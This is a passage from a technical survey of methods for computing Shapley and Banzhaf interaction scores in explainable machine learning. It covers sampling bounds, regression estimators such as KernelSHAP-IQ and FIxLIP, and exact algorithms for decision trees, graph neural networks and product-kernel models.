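| 100 | Pair | 100 | 223 | 107 | 91 |
| 100 | Triple | 10,000 | 5,770 | 2,270 | 364 |
| 1,000 | Pair | 1,000 | 2,030 | 224 | 286 |
| 1,000 | Triple | 1,000,000 | 507,000 | 30,400 | 1,140 |

The budget B must greatly exceed n^(k−1) to keep the sampling error small. For triples among 30 features, a budget of n^(k−1) = 900 gives a standard error (the square root of the variance) of up to 0.89 · M, nearly as large as the largest output. A budget of 90,000 lowers this limit to 0.09 · M.

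The table also shows that Γ does not have to grow as n^(k−1). With SHAP-IQ's sampling, Γ for pairs is exactly 4 · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n−1))², which grows only as the square of log(n). For triples, it grows as n · log(n) instead of n². At 1,000 features, this sampling reduces the bound about ninefold for pairs and seventeenfold for triples. Size-uniform sampling is therefore a poor choice for estimating Shapley interactions for many features, at least when this estimator is used by itself.

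We can also match the sampling to a single group S by making p(T) proportional to the weights in its index. Thies and colleagues show that the variance bound is then 4^k · M² / B, which is 64 · M² / B for triples. Each group needs its own draws, so with 100 features, size-uniform sampling has the better bound once we want scores for more than about 90 triples.

### Many scores at once

The guarantees apply to one score at a time. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so even if each 95% interval is accurate, about 250 of the intervals will miss the true score.

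All the intervals have at least a 95% chance of being right if each one has an error probability of at most 0.05/4,950, or about 0.00001. This holds even though the scores share the same samples, because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the individual chances. Keeping the same ε then takes 4,950 times as many draws with Chebyshev's inequality, but only five times as many with the normal approximation, where the interval widens from 1.96 to 4.4 standard errors. However, the normal approximation is least reliable for very small probabilities, especially when a few rare updates are very large.

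### Small interactions and rankings

All these bounds are on absolute error, which can be larger than the interactions being estimated. For pairs among 30 features with M = 1, size-uniform sampling with 10,000 draws gives a standard error of up to 0.09. At that error, an interaction of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from noise. Guaranteeing a standard error of at most 0.005 would take about 3.2 million draws.

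The theorems do not guarantee a correct ranking either. Fumagalli and colleagues measure precision at ten but prove nothing about it. Rankings are especially vulnerable to rare coalitions with large importance weights.

Suppose we estimate all 161,700 triples among 100 features from 10,000 size-uniform draws. About 99 of the draws will contain exactly 97 features. The importance weight for the three missing features is 166,650, which we divide by the 10,000 draws, so this one evaluation changes the triple's score by about −17 times the output. With 97 of 100 features visible, the output is probably close to that of the full input, so it is unlikely to be near zero. The list of the strongest interactions would then consist largely of triples that were the only features missing from a draw. SHAP-IQ's own sampling makes these jumps smaller but does not eliminate them.

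For any one triple, such a jump is very unlikely. The two coalitions with the largest weights, S alone and everything except S, account for 59% of Γ, but 10,000 draws miss both 99.9% of the time. Most scores will therefore have errors smaller than the bound, but a few will be very wrong, and the top of the list will consist mainly of those few.

Testing the leading groups again with fresh coalitions is a good safeguard. Computing 100 derivatives for each of the top ten triples takes at most 8,000 evaluations. If three features have no joint effect, all their derivatives are zero, so the false score disappears.

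### The value function itself

The guarantees apply to a given v. More draws narrow the intervals around the scores for the chosen placeholder or background rows, even if that choice is unsuitable. Seeing how much the choice affects the scores requires repeating the analysis with another placeholder or set of rows.

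## Can the scores be fitted by regression instead?

SHAP-IQ's updates contain the model's whole output, so even two features that never interact get noisy scores. A regression fits all the scores together, so only the part of the output that the scores don't explain adds noise. But it needs at least as many model evaluations as there are scores, which becomes a problem at higher orders because the number of scores grows quickly.

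### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP together with SHAP in 2017. It uses an older result, that the Shapley values are the additive scores that best reproduce v. They minimise

Σ μ(|T|) · [v(T) − v(∅) − Σ_{i ∈ T} φ(i)]², with μ(t) = 1 / C(n−2, t−1),

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and the scores φ(i) must add up to v(N) − v(∅). Up to a constant factor, these are the weights in SHAP-IQ's formula for single features.

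Instead of evaluating every coalition, KernelSHAP draws some with probability proportional to μ and solves the same problem on this sample.

Without feature 4, the four-feature game has six coalitions besides the empty and full ones. All six have weight 1, and fitting them all gives the Shapley values 5/3, 8/3 and 8/3. If we evaluate only {1}, {2,3}, {2} and {1,3}, whose outputs are 1, 4, 0 and 1, the fit gives 2, 3 and 2 instead. The scores must add up to 7, so {1} implies a score of 1 for feature 1, while {2,3} implies 7 − 4 = 3, and the fit averages the two to get 2. Similarly, {2} and {1,3} imply 0 and 6 for feature 2, which average to 3, and feature 3 gets the remaining 2.

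This sample contains each coalition together with its complement. Musco and Witter report that such paired sampling improves KernelSHAP substantially. This is because the fit then depends only on the difference between the two outputs in each pair. The parity of a group with an even number of features is the same for a coalition and its complement, so the group's Fourier term cancels in that difference. If the game had no term for {1,2,3}, the same four evaluations would give exactly the correct Shapley values, 1, 2 and 2, even though features 2 and 3 interact.

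The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the sum of squares, but the scores that minimise this estimate are biased. The bias seems to matter little. Musco and Witter recount that Covert and Lee built an unbiased version of KernelSHAP and found it less accurate than the original.

### One unknown for every group

The fitting problem that defines the faithful Shapley index is the same regression with one unknown I(S) for every group S of up to k features. The quantity to minimise is

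Σ μ(|T|) · [v(T) − Σ_{S ⊆ T, |S| ≤ k} I(S)]²,

again with an exact match at the empty and full coalitions. We can picture a table with a row for each coalition and a column for each group, where an entry is 1 if the coalition contains the whole group and 0 otherwise. We can estimate the index by sampling rows and solving the smaller regression, without computing any derivatives.

In the example with k = 2 and feature 4 left out, the faithful scores are off by 1/3 on each of the six middle coalitions. Their squared errors add up to 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the Shapley-Taylor scores.

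If v has no interactions above order k, the fit is exact as soon as the sample determines all the unknowns. Otherwise the unexplained part of v adds noise. The effect is easiest to calculate for the faithful Banzhaf index, which Tsai and colleagues define by the same kind of regression with equal weights for all coalitions. Let D be the number of unknowns, including the constant, and R² the share of the variance of v that the best fit explains. If the unexplained part behaves like random noise, the variance of an estimated Fourier coefficient is roughly

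- Var(v) / B with maximum sample reuse;
- (1 − R²) · Var(v) / (B − D) with regression.

Regression is therefore better once B exceeds about D/R². With 100 features and k = 2, D is 5,051. If R² is 0.9, the break-even point is about 5,600 evaluations. At 10,000 evaluations, the regression has a fifth of the variance, but at 5,200, when there are barely more samples than unknowns, it has 3.5 times as much.

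### KernelSHAP-IQ

For the Shapley interaction index, researchers long had no such regression. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, found one by fitting one order at a time:

1. Sample coalitions as in KernelSHAP and evaluate them.
2. Fit the Shapley values, and subtract what they predict from the outputs.
3. Fit the pair interactions to the remainder. Each pair contributes −1/2 times its score to every coalition that contains exactly one of its two features, and nothing to the others.
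4. For triples, subtract again and fit the next order.

The factor −1/2 is there because the Shapley values of two features each include half of their interaction. The halves add up to the full interaction when both features are present, but when only one is present, its half has to be subtracted.

Step 3 also uses new weights. A coalition of size t gets weight 1 / C(n−4, t−2), except that coalitions of size 0, 1, n − 1 and n get a very large weight. In the four-feature game, the remainder after step 2 is −2/3 for {1} and −4/3 for its complement {2,3,4}. The pair scores predict the same value for a coalition and its complement, so the fit gives both their average, −1. This matches the true interactions of feature 1 with the other three, which are 1, 1 and 0, because −1/2 times their sum is −1.

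Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this regression over all coalitions gives the exact Shapley interactions for pairs when n is at least 4. For higher orders, they have only a conjecture, which requires n ≥ 2k and treats the smallest and largest coalitions separately, using the index's own weights. They checked it numerically on random games with up to 11 features and found no discrepancy. The method should therefore converge for triples too, but nobody has proved that it does. Even for pairs, the theorem does not give the size of the error at a given budget.

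They also test a shortcut that fits all orders in a single regression with the KernelSHAP weights. Its interaction scores do not converge to the Shapley interaction index. The shortcut can represent the same functions as the faithful regression and weights the coalitions in the same way, so the two fit the same function when all coalitions are used. The shortcut's top-order scores are then the faithful Shapley scores. In the eleven-person example with p = 0.1, it would give each pair −0.091 instead of 0, even if we evaluated every coalition.

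Its single-feature scores do converge to the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues observed this but did not prove it. It happens because the best additive fit to the best order-k fit is also the best additive fit to v, if both fits use the same weights.

### Measured errors

The table shows how many evaluations each method needed to reach a given mean squared error on pairs, averaged over ten runs. The first model is a small neural network that predicts house prices from 8 features, and the second is the DistilBERT sentiment model applied to a 14-word sentence.

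| Model | Target error | KernelSHAP-IQ | Single regression | SVARM-IQ | SHAP-IQ | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.002 | 75 | 50 | 130 | 180 | 195 |
| House prices | 0.001 | 85 | 70 | 170 | 240 | 600 |
| Sentiment | 0.001 | 2,800 | never | 2,800 | 5,500 | over 16,384 |
| Sentiment | 0.0005 | 4,000 | never | 4,000 | 7,200 | over 16,384 |

KernelSHAP-IQ needs about twice as many evaluations as unknowns on house prices, which has 36 unknowns, but 27 times as many on the sentiment model, which has 105. It also does no better than SVARM-IQ on the sentiment model. This is probably because words interact in larger groups, which a fit with only single features and pairs leaves unexplained. Reaching the lower error on the sentiment model takes about a quarter of all 16,384 coalitions.

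Results were similar in the other tests. Both regressions were clearly more accurate than the sampling methods on bike rental data with 12 features. KernelSHAP-IQ was also the most accurate on ResNet18, where the single regression was very inaccurate. On the vision transformer, SVARM-IQ was better for pairs, and the regressions were better for single features and triples.

In synthetic games with 20 and 40 features, both regressions were much more accurate than the other methods, and the single regression's bias was not yet limiting its accuracy. But these games contained only AND terms of at most four features, and regression was less accurate than SHAP-IQ in the earlier games with larger terms. The tests on real models are therefore better evidence, although none of those models had more than 16 features.

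### Choosing the coalitions to sample

KernelSHAP chooses its sampling probabilities heuristically. A more principled approach is to sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. A coalition's leverage score measures how strongly the regression's fitted value for that coalition depends on the model's output for it. A coalition with a high score provides information that the others cannot replace.

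Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole table of 2^n rows, but Musco and Witter found a simple formula for the scores in the Shapley regression. The score of T is proportional to 1 / C(n,|T|), so we can draw a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, KernelSHAP takes 20% of its samples from coalitions of size 1 or 99, while leverage sampling takes 2%.

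The method needs on the order of n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) evaluations to bring the squared misfit within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum with probability 1 − δ. With paired sampling and sampling without replacement, it had about half the error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP on average. Musco and Witter note that Chen and colleagues (2025) have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

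These results cover single features only, but a short argument extends them to interactions for the faithful Banzhaf index. We can write the fit as a sum of parities of up to k features. Over all coalitions, different parities are uncorrelated, and the square of each is always 1, so every coalition has the same leverage score. Sampling coalitions uniformly is therefore leverage sampling, and by the standard theory, a fixed accuracy takes on the order of D · log(D) evaluations, where D is the number of parities. With 100 features, that is about 43,000 evaluations for pairs and 2 million for triples, up to a constant factor.

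For the faithful Shapley index, the scores depend only on coalition size, because the regression treats all features alike. A program would therefore need to compute at most n − 1 distinct scores. Experiments are needed to test whether this would reduce the error as much as it does for single features.

### The size of the regression

With 100 features, the regression has 5,050 unknowns at order 2 and 166,750 at order 3. Thies and colleagues give the running time of ordinary least squares as proportional to B · n^(2k), so at a fixed budget, doubling the number of features multiplies the running time by 16 for pairs and by 64 for triples.

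The next table assumes the fewest possible evaluations, one per unknown. It also assumes 100 milliseconds per evaluation, 100 billion multiplications per second and 8 bytes per number. The matrix is the one the solver inverts, with a row and a column for each unknown.

| n | Order k | Unknowns | Evaluations | Fit | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 469 | 47 seconds | 1 millisecond | 1.8 megabytes |
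| 100 | 2 | 5,050 | 8 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 204 megabytes |
| 100 | 3 | 166,750 | 4.6 hours | 13 hours | 222 gigabytes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500,500 | 14 hours | 15 days | 2 terabytes |

For triples among 100 features, fitting the regression takes longer than running the language model. A useful budget would be several times larger, and both steps would then take longer.

### Fewer evaluations than unknowns

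With 5,000 evaluations and 5,050 unknowns, infinitely many sets of scores fit the sample perfectly, and the matrix has no inverse. It is common to choose the solution with the smallest sum of squares, but this spreads effects over unrelated groups. Suppose the sampled coalitions that contain the pair {1,2} are exactly those that contain {3,4}. If {1,2} has an interaction of 4 and {3,4} has none, this solution gives each pair a score of 2.

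LASSO adds to the sum of squares a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the scores. This sets many scores to exactly zero and works well when only a few are large. If s of the D parities have non-zero coefficients and we sample coalitions uniformly, standard results on sparse regression imply that the number of evaluations needed grows roughly as s · log(D). With 100 features and 20 non-zero coefficients, s · log(D) is about 170 at order 2 and 240 at order 3, so the number of evaluations grows by about 40% while the number of unknowns grows 33-fold.

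Several problems remain:

- LASSO cannot tell {1,2} from {3,4} in the example above, because scores of 4 and 0 have the same penalty as scores of 2 and 2.
- The penalty pulls large scores towards zero. Refitting the selected groups by ordinary least squares corrects this, provided that the selection was right.
- Interactions above order k still act as noise.
- The faithful scores may not be sparse even when v is simple. The AND of five features discussed earlier has 15 non-zero scores at k = 2.
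- The program still has to list every group. With 5,000 evaluations, the table for triples among 100 features has 834 million entries, and for 1,000 features it has 833 billion.

Avoiding the list altogether takes a different kind of algorithm, which a later section describes.

### FIxLIP and the pairing of images with captions

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression called FIxLIP to explain CLIP's similarity score for an image and a caption. The features are image patches and text tokens, and FIxLIP scores single features and pairs, including pairs of a patch and a token.

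FIxLIP masks features at random, keeping each one visible with probability p independently of the others, and minimises the average squared error over these masks. At p = 1/2, the result is the faithful Banzhaf index. A higher p hides less of the input, which helps because an image with half its patches missing can be hard to recognise and a caption with half its words missing is often ambiguous.

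Independence also reduces the computation per evaluation. CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, so we can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions and then compare every image with every caption. This gives a million values of v, whereas pairing each image with one caption would give only 1,000.

The million values are not independent, since each masked image occurs in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimated misfit is still unbiased and bound its variance. We can split the variance of the squared misfit into three parts, which depend on the image mask alone, the caption mask alone, and their combination. Pairing every masked image with every masked caption divides the first two parts by 1,000 and the third by a million. The estimate is never worse than one from 1,000 separate pairs, but it is much better only if the third part makes up most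 of the variance.

In practice, the time spent running the model fell by a factor of more than 20, but the total time fell by a factor of only about 5, because the regression and the other processing steps still have to be done.

A larger version of CLIP splits an image into 196 patches, which together with a caption of 30 tokens gives 25,425 pairs of features. Baniecki and colleagues reduce this number by either keeping the 72 features with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or fitting only the 5,880 pairs of a patch and a token. Like all screening by individual scores, the first option can miss strong interactions between features whose individual scores are small. They suggest sparse regression as a future improvement. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same regression to a biomedical version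 of CLIP.

One test combines four images into one and names several of the objects in the caption. It measures the share of the total interaction strength that has the right sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other objects. With four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.85 at p = 0.7, and single-feature Banzhaf values scored 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of random scores. XCLIP, which estimates only interactions between image and text, scored 0.92. But it did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues used the scores to choose which parts of the input to delete, probably because it leaves out single features and interactions within the image or the caption.

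FIxLIP with Shapley interactions scored 0.86 on the four-object test. It cannot use the cross-modal trick, and in about the same running time as the Banzhaf version it had only 131,072 values of v, a sixteenth as many. The Banzhaf version's additional values therefore brought no visible gain on this test.

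## Which models allow exact interaction scores in polynomial time?

Sampling and regression use only a model's outputs, so they work for any model but leave some error. For a few kinds of model, we can instead use the internal structure to compute exact scores in polynomial time. Decision trees are the most important case, because tree ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM are among the most common models for tabular data.

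A decision tree sends an input from its root to one of its leaves. Each node before the leaf tests one feature, for example whether income exceeds 30,000, and the leaf holds the output. A tree of depth 6 can test up to 63 different features, but at most six of them decide whether an input reaches a particular leaf.

A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Interaction indices are linear in the value function v, so the scores for a tree or a whole ensemble are sums of the leaves' scores, and we only need a way to score one leaf. For a classifier, this applies to the logit, not the probability.

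### What a tree does with a masked feature

Algorithms for trees use one of two value functions. The interventional function averages the model's output over background rows. The path-dependent function needs no background rows because, when the tree tests a masked feature, the function follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training data that went that way.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when conditions A and B both hold, and 0 otherwise. Among ten training rows, A and B each hold in five and hold together in four. We explain an input for which both hold.

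| Value function | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests A first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests B first | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

In the tree that tests A first, B is tested only on the five rows where A holds, and four of those have B, so v({A}) is 0.8. The other tree tests B at the root, where five of ten rows have it, so v({A}) is 0.5. The two trees compute the same function, yet the Shapley values of A and B are swapped. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge this inconsistency but note that the path-dependent version is more widely used because it is fast. The running time of the interventional version grows with the number of background rows.

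The interaction also differs by a factor of four between the two value functions, though both scores are exact, so an algorithm for one can't provide the true scores needed to test an estimator for the other. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) relates the path-dependent version to the conditional value function. The path-dependent version is a less computationally demanding substitute, so the hardness results for conditional values don't apply to it.

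### The interventional score of one leaf

Take the explained input x and a single background row b. For each feature on the path to a leaf, there are four possibilities:

- x passes the leaf's tests on the feature and b fails, so the feature must be visible;
- b passes and x fails, so the feature must be masked;
- both pass, so the feature doesn't matter;
- both fail, so no coalition reaches the leaf.

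Let R be the set of features that must be visible and L the set that must be masked. The leaf contributes its value c when T contains all of R and none of L.

The derivative of this contribution for a group S is zero unless every feature of S is in R or L. If they all are, T must also contain the rest of R and none of the rest of L. Only one of the 2^|S| terms in the derivative then reaches the leaf, namely the one that adds exactly the features of S that belong to R. Its sign is negative if S has an odd number of features in L. So

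I(S) = (−1)^u · c · P,

where u is the number of features of S in L, and P is the total weight that the index gives to the coalitions that satisfy the other conditions.

Let r′ be the number of features of R outside S, and l′ the number of features of L outside S. For the Shapley interaction index, we again merge S into one player and shuffle the players. P is the probability that the r′ features come before S and the l′ features come after it, which is r′! · l′! / (r′ + l′ + 1)!. For the Banzhaf index, each of these features is independently on the required side with probability 1/2, so P is 1/2^(r′ + l′).

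As an example, take a leaf of value 6 that needs features 1 and 2 present and feature 3 absent.

| Group | Sign | r′ | l′ | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | + | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| {3} | − | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3/2 |
| {1,2} | + | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | − | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| {1,2,3} | − | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

With all features visible, the input does not reach this leaf, because feature 3 is present. The leaf still affects the scores through the coalitions that reach it. The Shapley values 1, 1 and −2 add up to 0, which is the leaf's contribution to v(N) − v(∅).

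Thies and colleagues derive the same scores from Möbius coefficients. "Feature 3 is absent" equals 1 minus "feature 3 is present", so the leaf is an AND term of weight 6 for {1,2} minus an AND term of weight 6 for {1,2,3}. The Shapley interaction of {1,2} is then 6 − 6/2 = 3. In general, a leaf has one AND term for every subset of L, with alternating signs. If q(t) is the share of a t-feature AND term that an index gives to S, the leaf's score is

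c · Σ_i (−1)^(i+u) · C(l′, i) · q(|R| + u + i), with i running from 0 to l′.

The shares q are the weights in each index's Möbius formula. Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci found the Shapley version in 2023. The general formula works for any index with known shares, including the lower-order faithful Shapley scores. Thies and colleagues use it for ten indices. When a leaf has many features in L, the terms of the sum in the general formula become very large and nearly cancel, so the factorial formula is less prone to rounding error where it applies.

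Computing the score of one group takes one pass over the leaves. To find all the non-zero scores, it is better to go through the leaves and update only the groups on each path. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6 has at most 6,400 leaves with 15 pairs each, so at most 96,000 pairs can have non-zero scores. With 1,776 features, there are 1.58 million pairs, so at least 94% have a score of exactly zero.

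Thies and colleagues use this method with 50 background rows to compute exact scores for tree models. Their largest dataset has 1,776 features.

### TreeSHAP-IQ and its polynomials

The original TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, made it practical to compute path-dependent Shapley values and pairwise interactions. *Beyond TreeSHAP* presents TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that extends the computation to interactions of any order.

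For example, suppose a leaf has value 20 and its path tests features A, B, C and D. Of the training rows that reach each test, 1/2, 4/5, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively pass it and continue towards the leaf. With every feature masked, the leaf contributes 20 × 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1. If the explained input passes the test on A, making A visible replaces the share of 1/2 with 1, which doubles the contribution. The corresponding factors for B, C and D are 5/4, 2 and 4. If the input fails a test, making that feature visible multiplies the contribution by 0.

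A leaf's contribution at T is therefore a product with one factor for each visible feature. The derivative for {A,B} is also a product:

1 · (2 − 1) · (5/4 − 1) · (the factors of the visible features among C and D).

This gives 1/4 when C and D are masked, 1/2 with only C visible, 1 with only D visible and 2 with both. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum, which is the interaction, is 1.

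On a long path, there would be too many coalitions to list. But the Shapley weight depends only on how many features are visible, so it is enough to know the sum of the products for each coalition size. The coefficients of a polynomial contain exactly these sums. Here it is

(2 + y)(4 + y) = 8 + 6y + y².

The coefficient 8 comes from the coalition with both C and D, 6 is the sum over the two coalitions with exactly one of them, and 1 comes from the empty coalition. Weighting the coefficients gives 8/3 + 6/6 + 1/3 = 4, and 4 times 1/4 is again 1. Expanding a product of m such factors takes about m² steps instead of 2^m.

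TreeSHAP-IQ builds one polynomial from the factors of all the features on the path and divides out the factors of S to compute the score of S. It goes through the tree once, bringing the polynomials of leaves that share a branch to the same degree and adding them up. If a path tests the same feature twice, the feature's factor changes at the second test, and the algorithm subtracts the earlier contribution before adding the new one.

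For groups of k features, the running time per explained input and tree is proportional to

(number of leaves) · (depth) · C(n−1, k−1).

The last factor is the number of groups that contain the feature at the current node. With 20 features, it is 19 for pairs and 171 for triples. With 784 features, it is 783 and 306,153. An implementation can skip groups whose features haven't all appeared on the path. The stored polynomials take memory proportional to the squared depth times C(n,k).

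Muschalik and colleagues test the method on datasets with 8 to 20 features. It was about 10,000 times as fast as a naive computation on the German Credit data, which has 20 features, but no faster on the California housing data, which has eight features and therefore only 256 coalitions. For one of the houses, latitude has a positive Shapley value, and the interaction scores show that most of this value comes from an interaction with longitude, so the exact location matters, not latitude alone.

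For one German Credit prediction, with interactions computed up to order 7, the effects became small at order 5 and had almost vanished at orders 6 and 7. This is a single prediction, but choosing a maximum order requires this kind of evidence, which is hard to get for a model without a tree structure.

### Quadrature-TreeSHAP

Wettenstein and colleagues average over p, the probability that each outside feature is visible, as in the fast transform for a full table of v. This lets them avoid polynomial coefficients.

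For a single leaf, C multiplies the contribution by 2 with probability p and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so its expected factor is 1 + p. The expected factor of D is 1 + 3p. The features are visible independently, so the expected product is (1 + p)(1 + 3p), and its average over p is 4, as before.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, computes this average from a few well-chosen values of p. With two points, the product is 1.98 at p = 0.211 and 6.02 at p = 0.789, and the mean is 4. This result is exact because m points give the exact average of any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1.

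If a path has at most d different features, the polynomial for a group of k features has degree at most d − k, so (d − k + 1)/2 points, rounded up, are enough. Larger groups need fewer points because more factors drop out.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight points, which is exact for pairs if no path has more than 17 different features. Longer paths introduce an integration error, but in the experiments it was too small to matter in single precision, the number format XGBoost uses for the scores it returns. The error is probably this small because the factors of a leaf can't all be large. If the explained input passes every test on the path, their product is the number of training rows divided by the number that reach the leaf, which limits how steeply the polynomial can rise.

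With a fixed number of points, the running time per input and tree is proportional to (number of nodes) · d^(k−1), where d is the number of features per path and k is the interaction order. The time doesn't depend on the total number of features for any order, and for single features it no longer depends on depth either. For triples with 784 features and 16 per path, the factor d^(k−1) is 256, while the corresponding factor in TreeSHAP-IQ's formula is 306,153.

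The next table shows how many seconds it took to compute all pairwise interactions for 100 rows. The times for TreeSHAP and GPUTreeSHAP, its version for graphics processors, are for the implementations in XGBoost.

| Model | Features | Most features on a path | TreeSHAP, CPU | Quadrature, CPU | GPUTreeSHAP | Quadrature, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, large | 8 | 8 | 59.6 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
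| Adult census, large | 14 | 14 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| Forest cover, large | 54 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small | 784 | 6 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 784 | 16 | over 600 | 12.9 | 35.2 | 7.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, very deep | 784 | 48 | over 600 | 3.4 | unsupported | 4.5 |

On an ordinary processor, the new method was faster in every comparison, with a median speedup of about 13 times for pairs. On a graphics processor, it was slower than GPUTreeSHAP in three of eleven cases, two of which are in the table. Speedups for single features were smaller, ranging from almost none to about 10 times.

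For higher-order interactions, Wettenstein and colleagues compared Python versions of their method and TreeSHAP-IQ, explaining one row at a time. Their method was 19 to 26 times as fast for triples. On one forest cover model, it was 12 times as fast for pairs and about 1,200 times as fast for groups of six. But neither program finished computing triples within ten minutes on the large California housing model, which has thousands of leaves per tree.

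The method is also more accurate on deep trees. On Fashion-MNIST, Shapley values from the old TreeSHAP stopped adding up correctly beyond a depth of 32, because its coefficients grow like binomial coefficients and then have to cancel. C(32,16) is about 600 million, and single precision keeps only about seven digits. At a quadrature point, every factor is positive and of moderate size, so nothing cancels within a leaf's product. Six points gave acceptable accuracy, and more than eight brought no visible improvement. This test covered only single features on one family of models, but interactions should need no more points because their polynomials have lower degree.

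An earlier method, TreeGrad, used quadrature for single features. The newer method adds support for interactions, a fixed number of quadrature points and a fast implementation. XGBoost's developers have accepted the CPU version, which is due to replace the old TreeSHAP in the release after 3.2.0.

### Fourier coefficients of a tree

Some methods need a tree's Fourier coefficients rather than one particular index. They apply to trees that take coalitions as input, where each node tests whether a feature is visible. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025) use such coefficients in *SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Representation*, and so do Butler and colleagues when they fit a tree to another model's outputs.

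A short recursion computes them. Suppose the root tests feature i, and we already know the coefficients G of the subtree for "masked" and H of the subtree for "visible". For every group S without i,

F(S) = [G(S) + H(S)] / 2

F(S ∪ {i}) = [G(S) − H(S)] / 2.

A leaf of value c has the single coefficient F(∅) = c, and from there we work up to the root.

The leaf of value 6 again serves as the example, in a tree that tests feature 1, then 2, then 3, and has the value 0 at all other leaves. At the lowest node, G(∅) is 6 and H(∅) is 0, so F(∅) and F({3}) are both 3. The node above, which tests feature 2 and has this subtree on its visible side, produces 3/2 for ∅ and {3}, and −3/2 for {2} and {2,3}. At the root, all values halve again, which leaves eight coefficients of plus or minus 3/4. F({1,2}) is 3/4, and multiplying it by (−2)² gives 3, the same Banzhaf interaction as the leaf formula.

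Each level can double the number of coefficients on a path, and a tree of depth d can have 2^d leaves, so the number of coefficients is of order 4^d in the worst case. Thies and colleagues take this bound from Gorji and colleagues. A full tree that tests a different feature at every node has at most (4^d + 2)/3 non-zero coefficients, which is 1,366 at depth 6, 349,526 at depth 10 and 1.4 billion at depth 16.

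The leaf formula skips most of this work when scoring pairs or triples because it never computes the larger groups. In a comparison on nine datasets, Thies and colleagues found it between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast as extracting the Fourier coefficients and converting them, except for triples from trees of depth 3, where the Fourier method could be slightly faster on large datasets. The Fourier coefficients are still useful for seeing how sparse a tree is or discarding its small terms.

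### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In a process called message passing, each layer updates a node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. After two layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes at most two steps away. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces GraphSHAP-IQ, which makes use of this limit.

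Suppose the features of a graph neural network are the nodes of its input graph, and masking a node replaces its data with a baseline but keeps its edges. Suppose also that the network sums or averages the final node vectors and that its output is linear in the result. Then v is a sum of functions, one for each node, and each function depends only on that node's neighbourhood, meaning the nodes whose data can reach it through the network's layers. A group of nodes can have a non-zero Möbius coefficient only if it fits inside one of these neighbourhoods. Evaluating v on all subsets of every neighbourhood is therefore enough to compute all the coefficients, and from them any of the indices.

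For a ring of 35 nodes and a two-layer network, each neighbourhood has five nodes. Many subsets belong to several neighbourhoods, and only 561 different coalitions remain, compared with 34 billion for full enumeration.

The cost is exponential in the size of the largest neighbourhood, so it is polynomial in n only if the neighbourhoods stay small. A node with 20 others in reach requires about two million evaluations. Adding layers makes the neighbourhoods larger. The argument would fail if a nonlinear step followed the pooling, because distant nodes could then interact. Thies and colleagues use GraphSHAP-IQ to compute exact scores for two-layer networks on molecular graphs with up to 35 nodes. The method suits molecules because an atom has few bonds, but it would not suit a social network, in which some people have thousands of contacts.

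### Product kernels

Support vector machines and Gaussian processes compare an input with each training point and sum the similarities using learned weights. With a product kernel, each similarity is a product of one factor per feature. The widely used Gaussian kernel has this form, since exp(−(a + b)) = exp(−a) · exp(−b).

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) show that exact Shapley values for single features can be computed in polynomial time for product-kernel methods (*Computing Exact Shapley Values in Polynomial Time for Product-Kernel Methods*). The argument used for trees extends this result to interactions.

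Each training point plays the part of a leaf. If x_j and b_j are the values of feature j in the explained input and a background row, let g_j be the similarity factor with x_j and h_j the factor with b_j. The training point's contribution is its weight times g_j for each visible feature and h_j for each masked one. The derivative for S is then

(weight) · Π_{j ∈ S} (g_j − h_j) · Π_{j ∈ T} g_j · Π_{other j} h_j.

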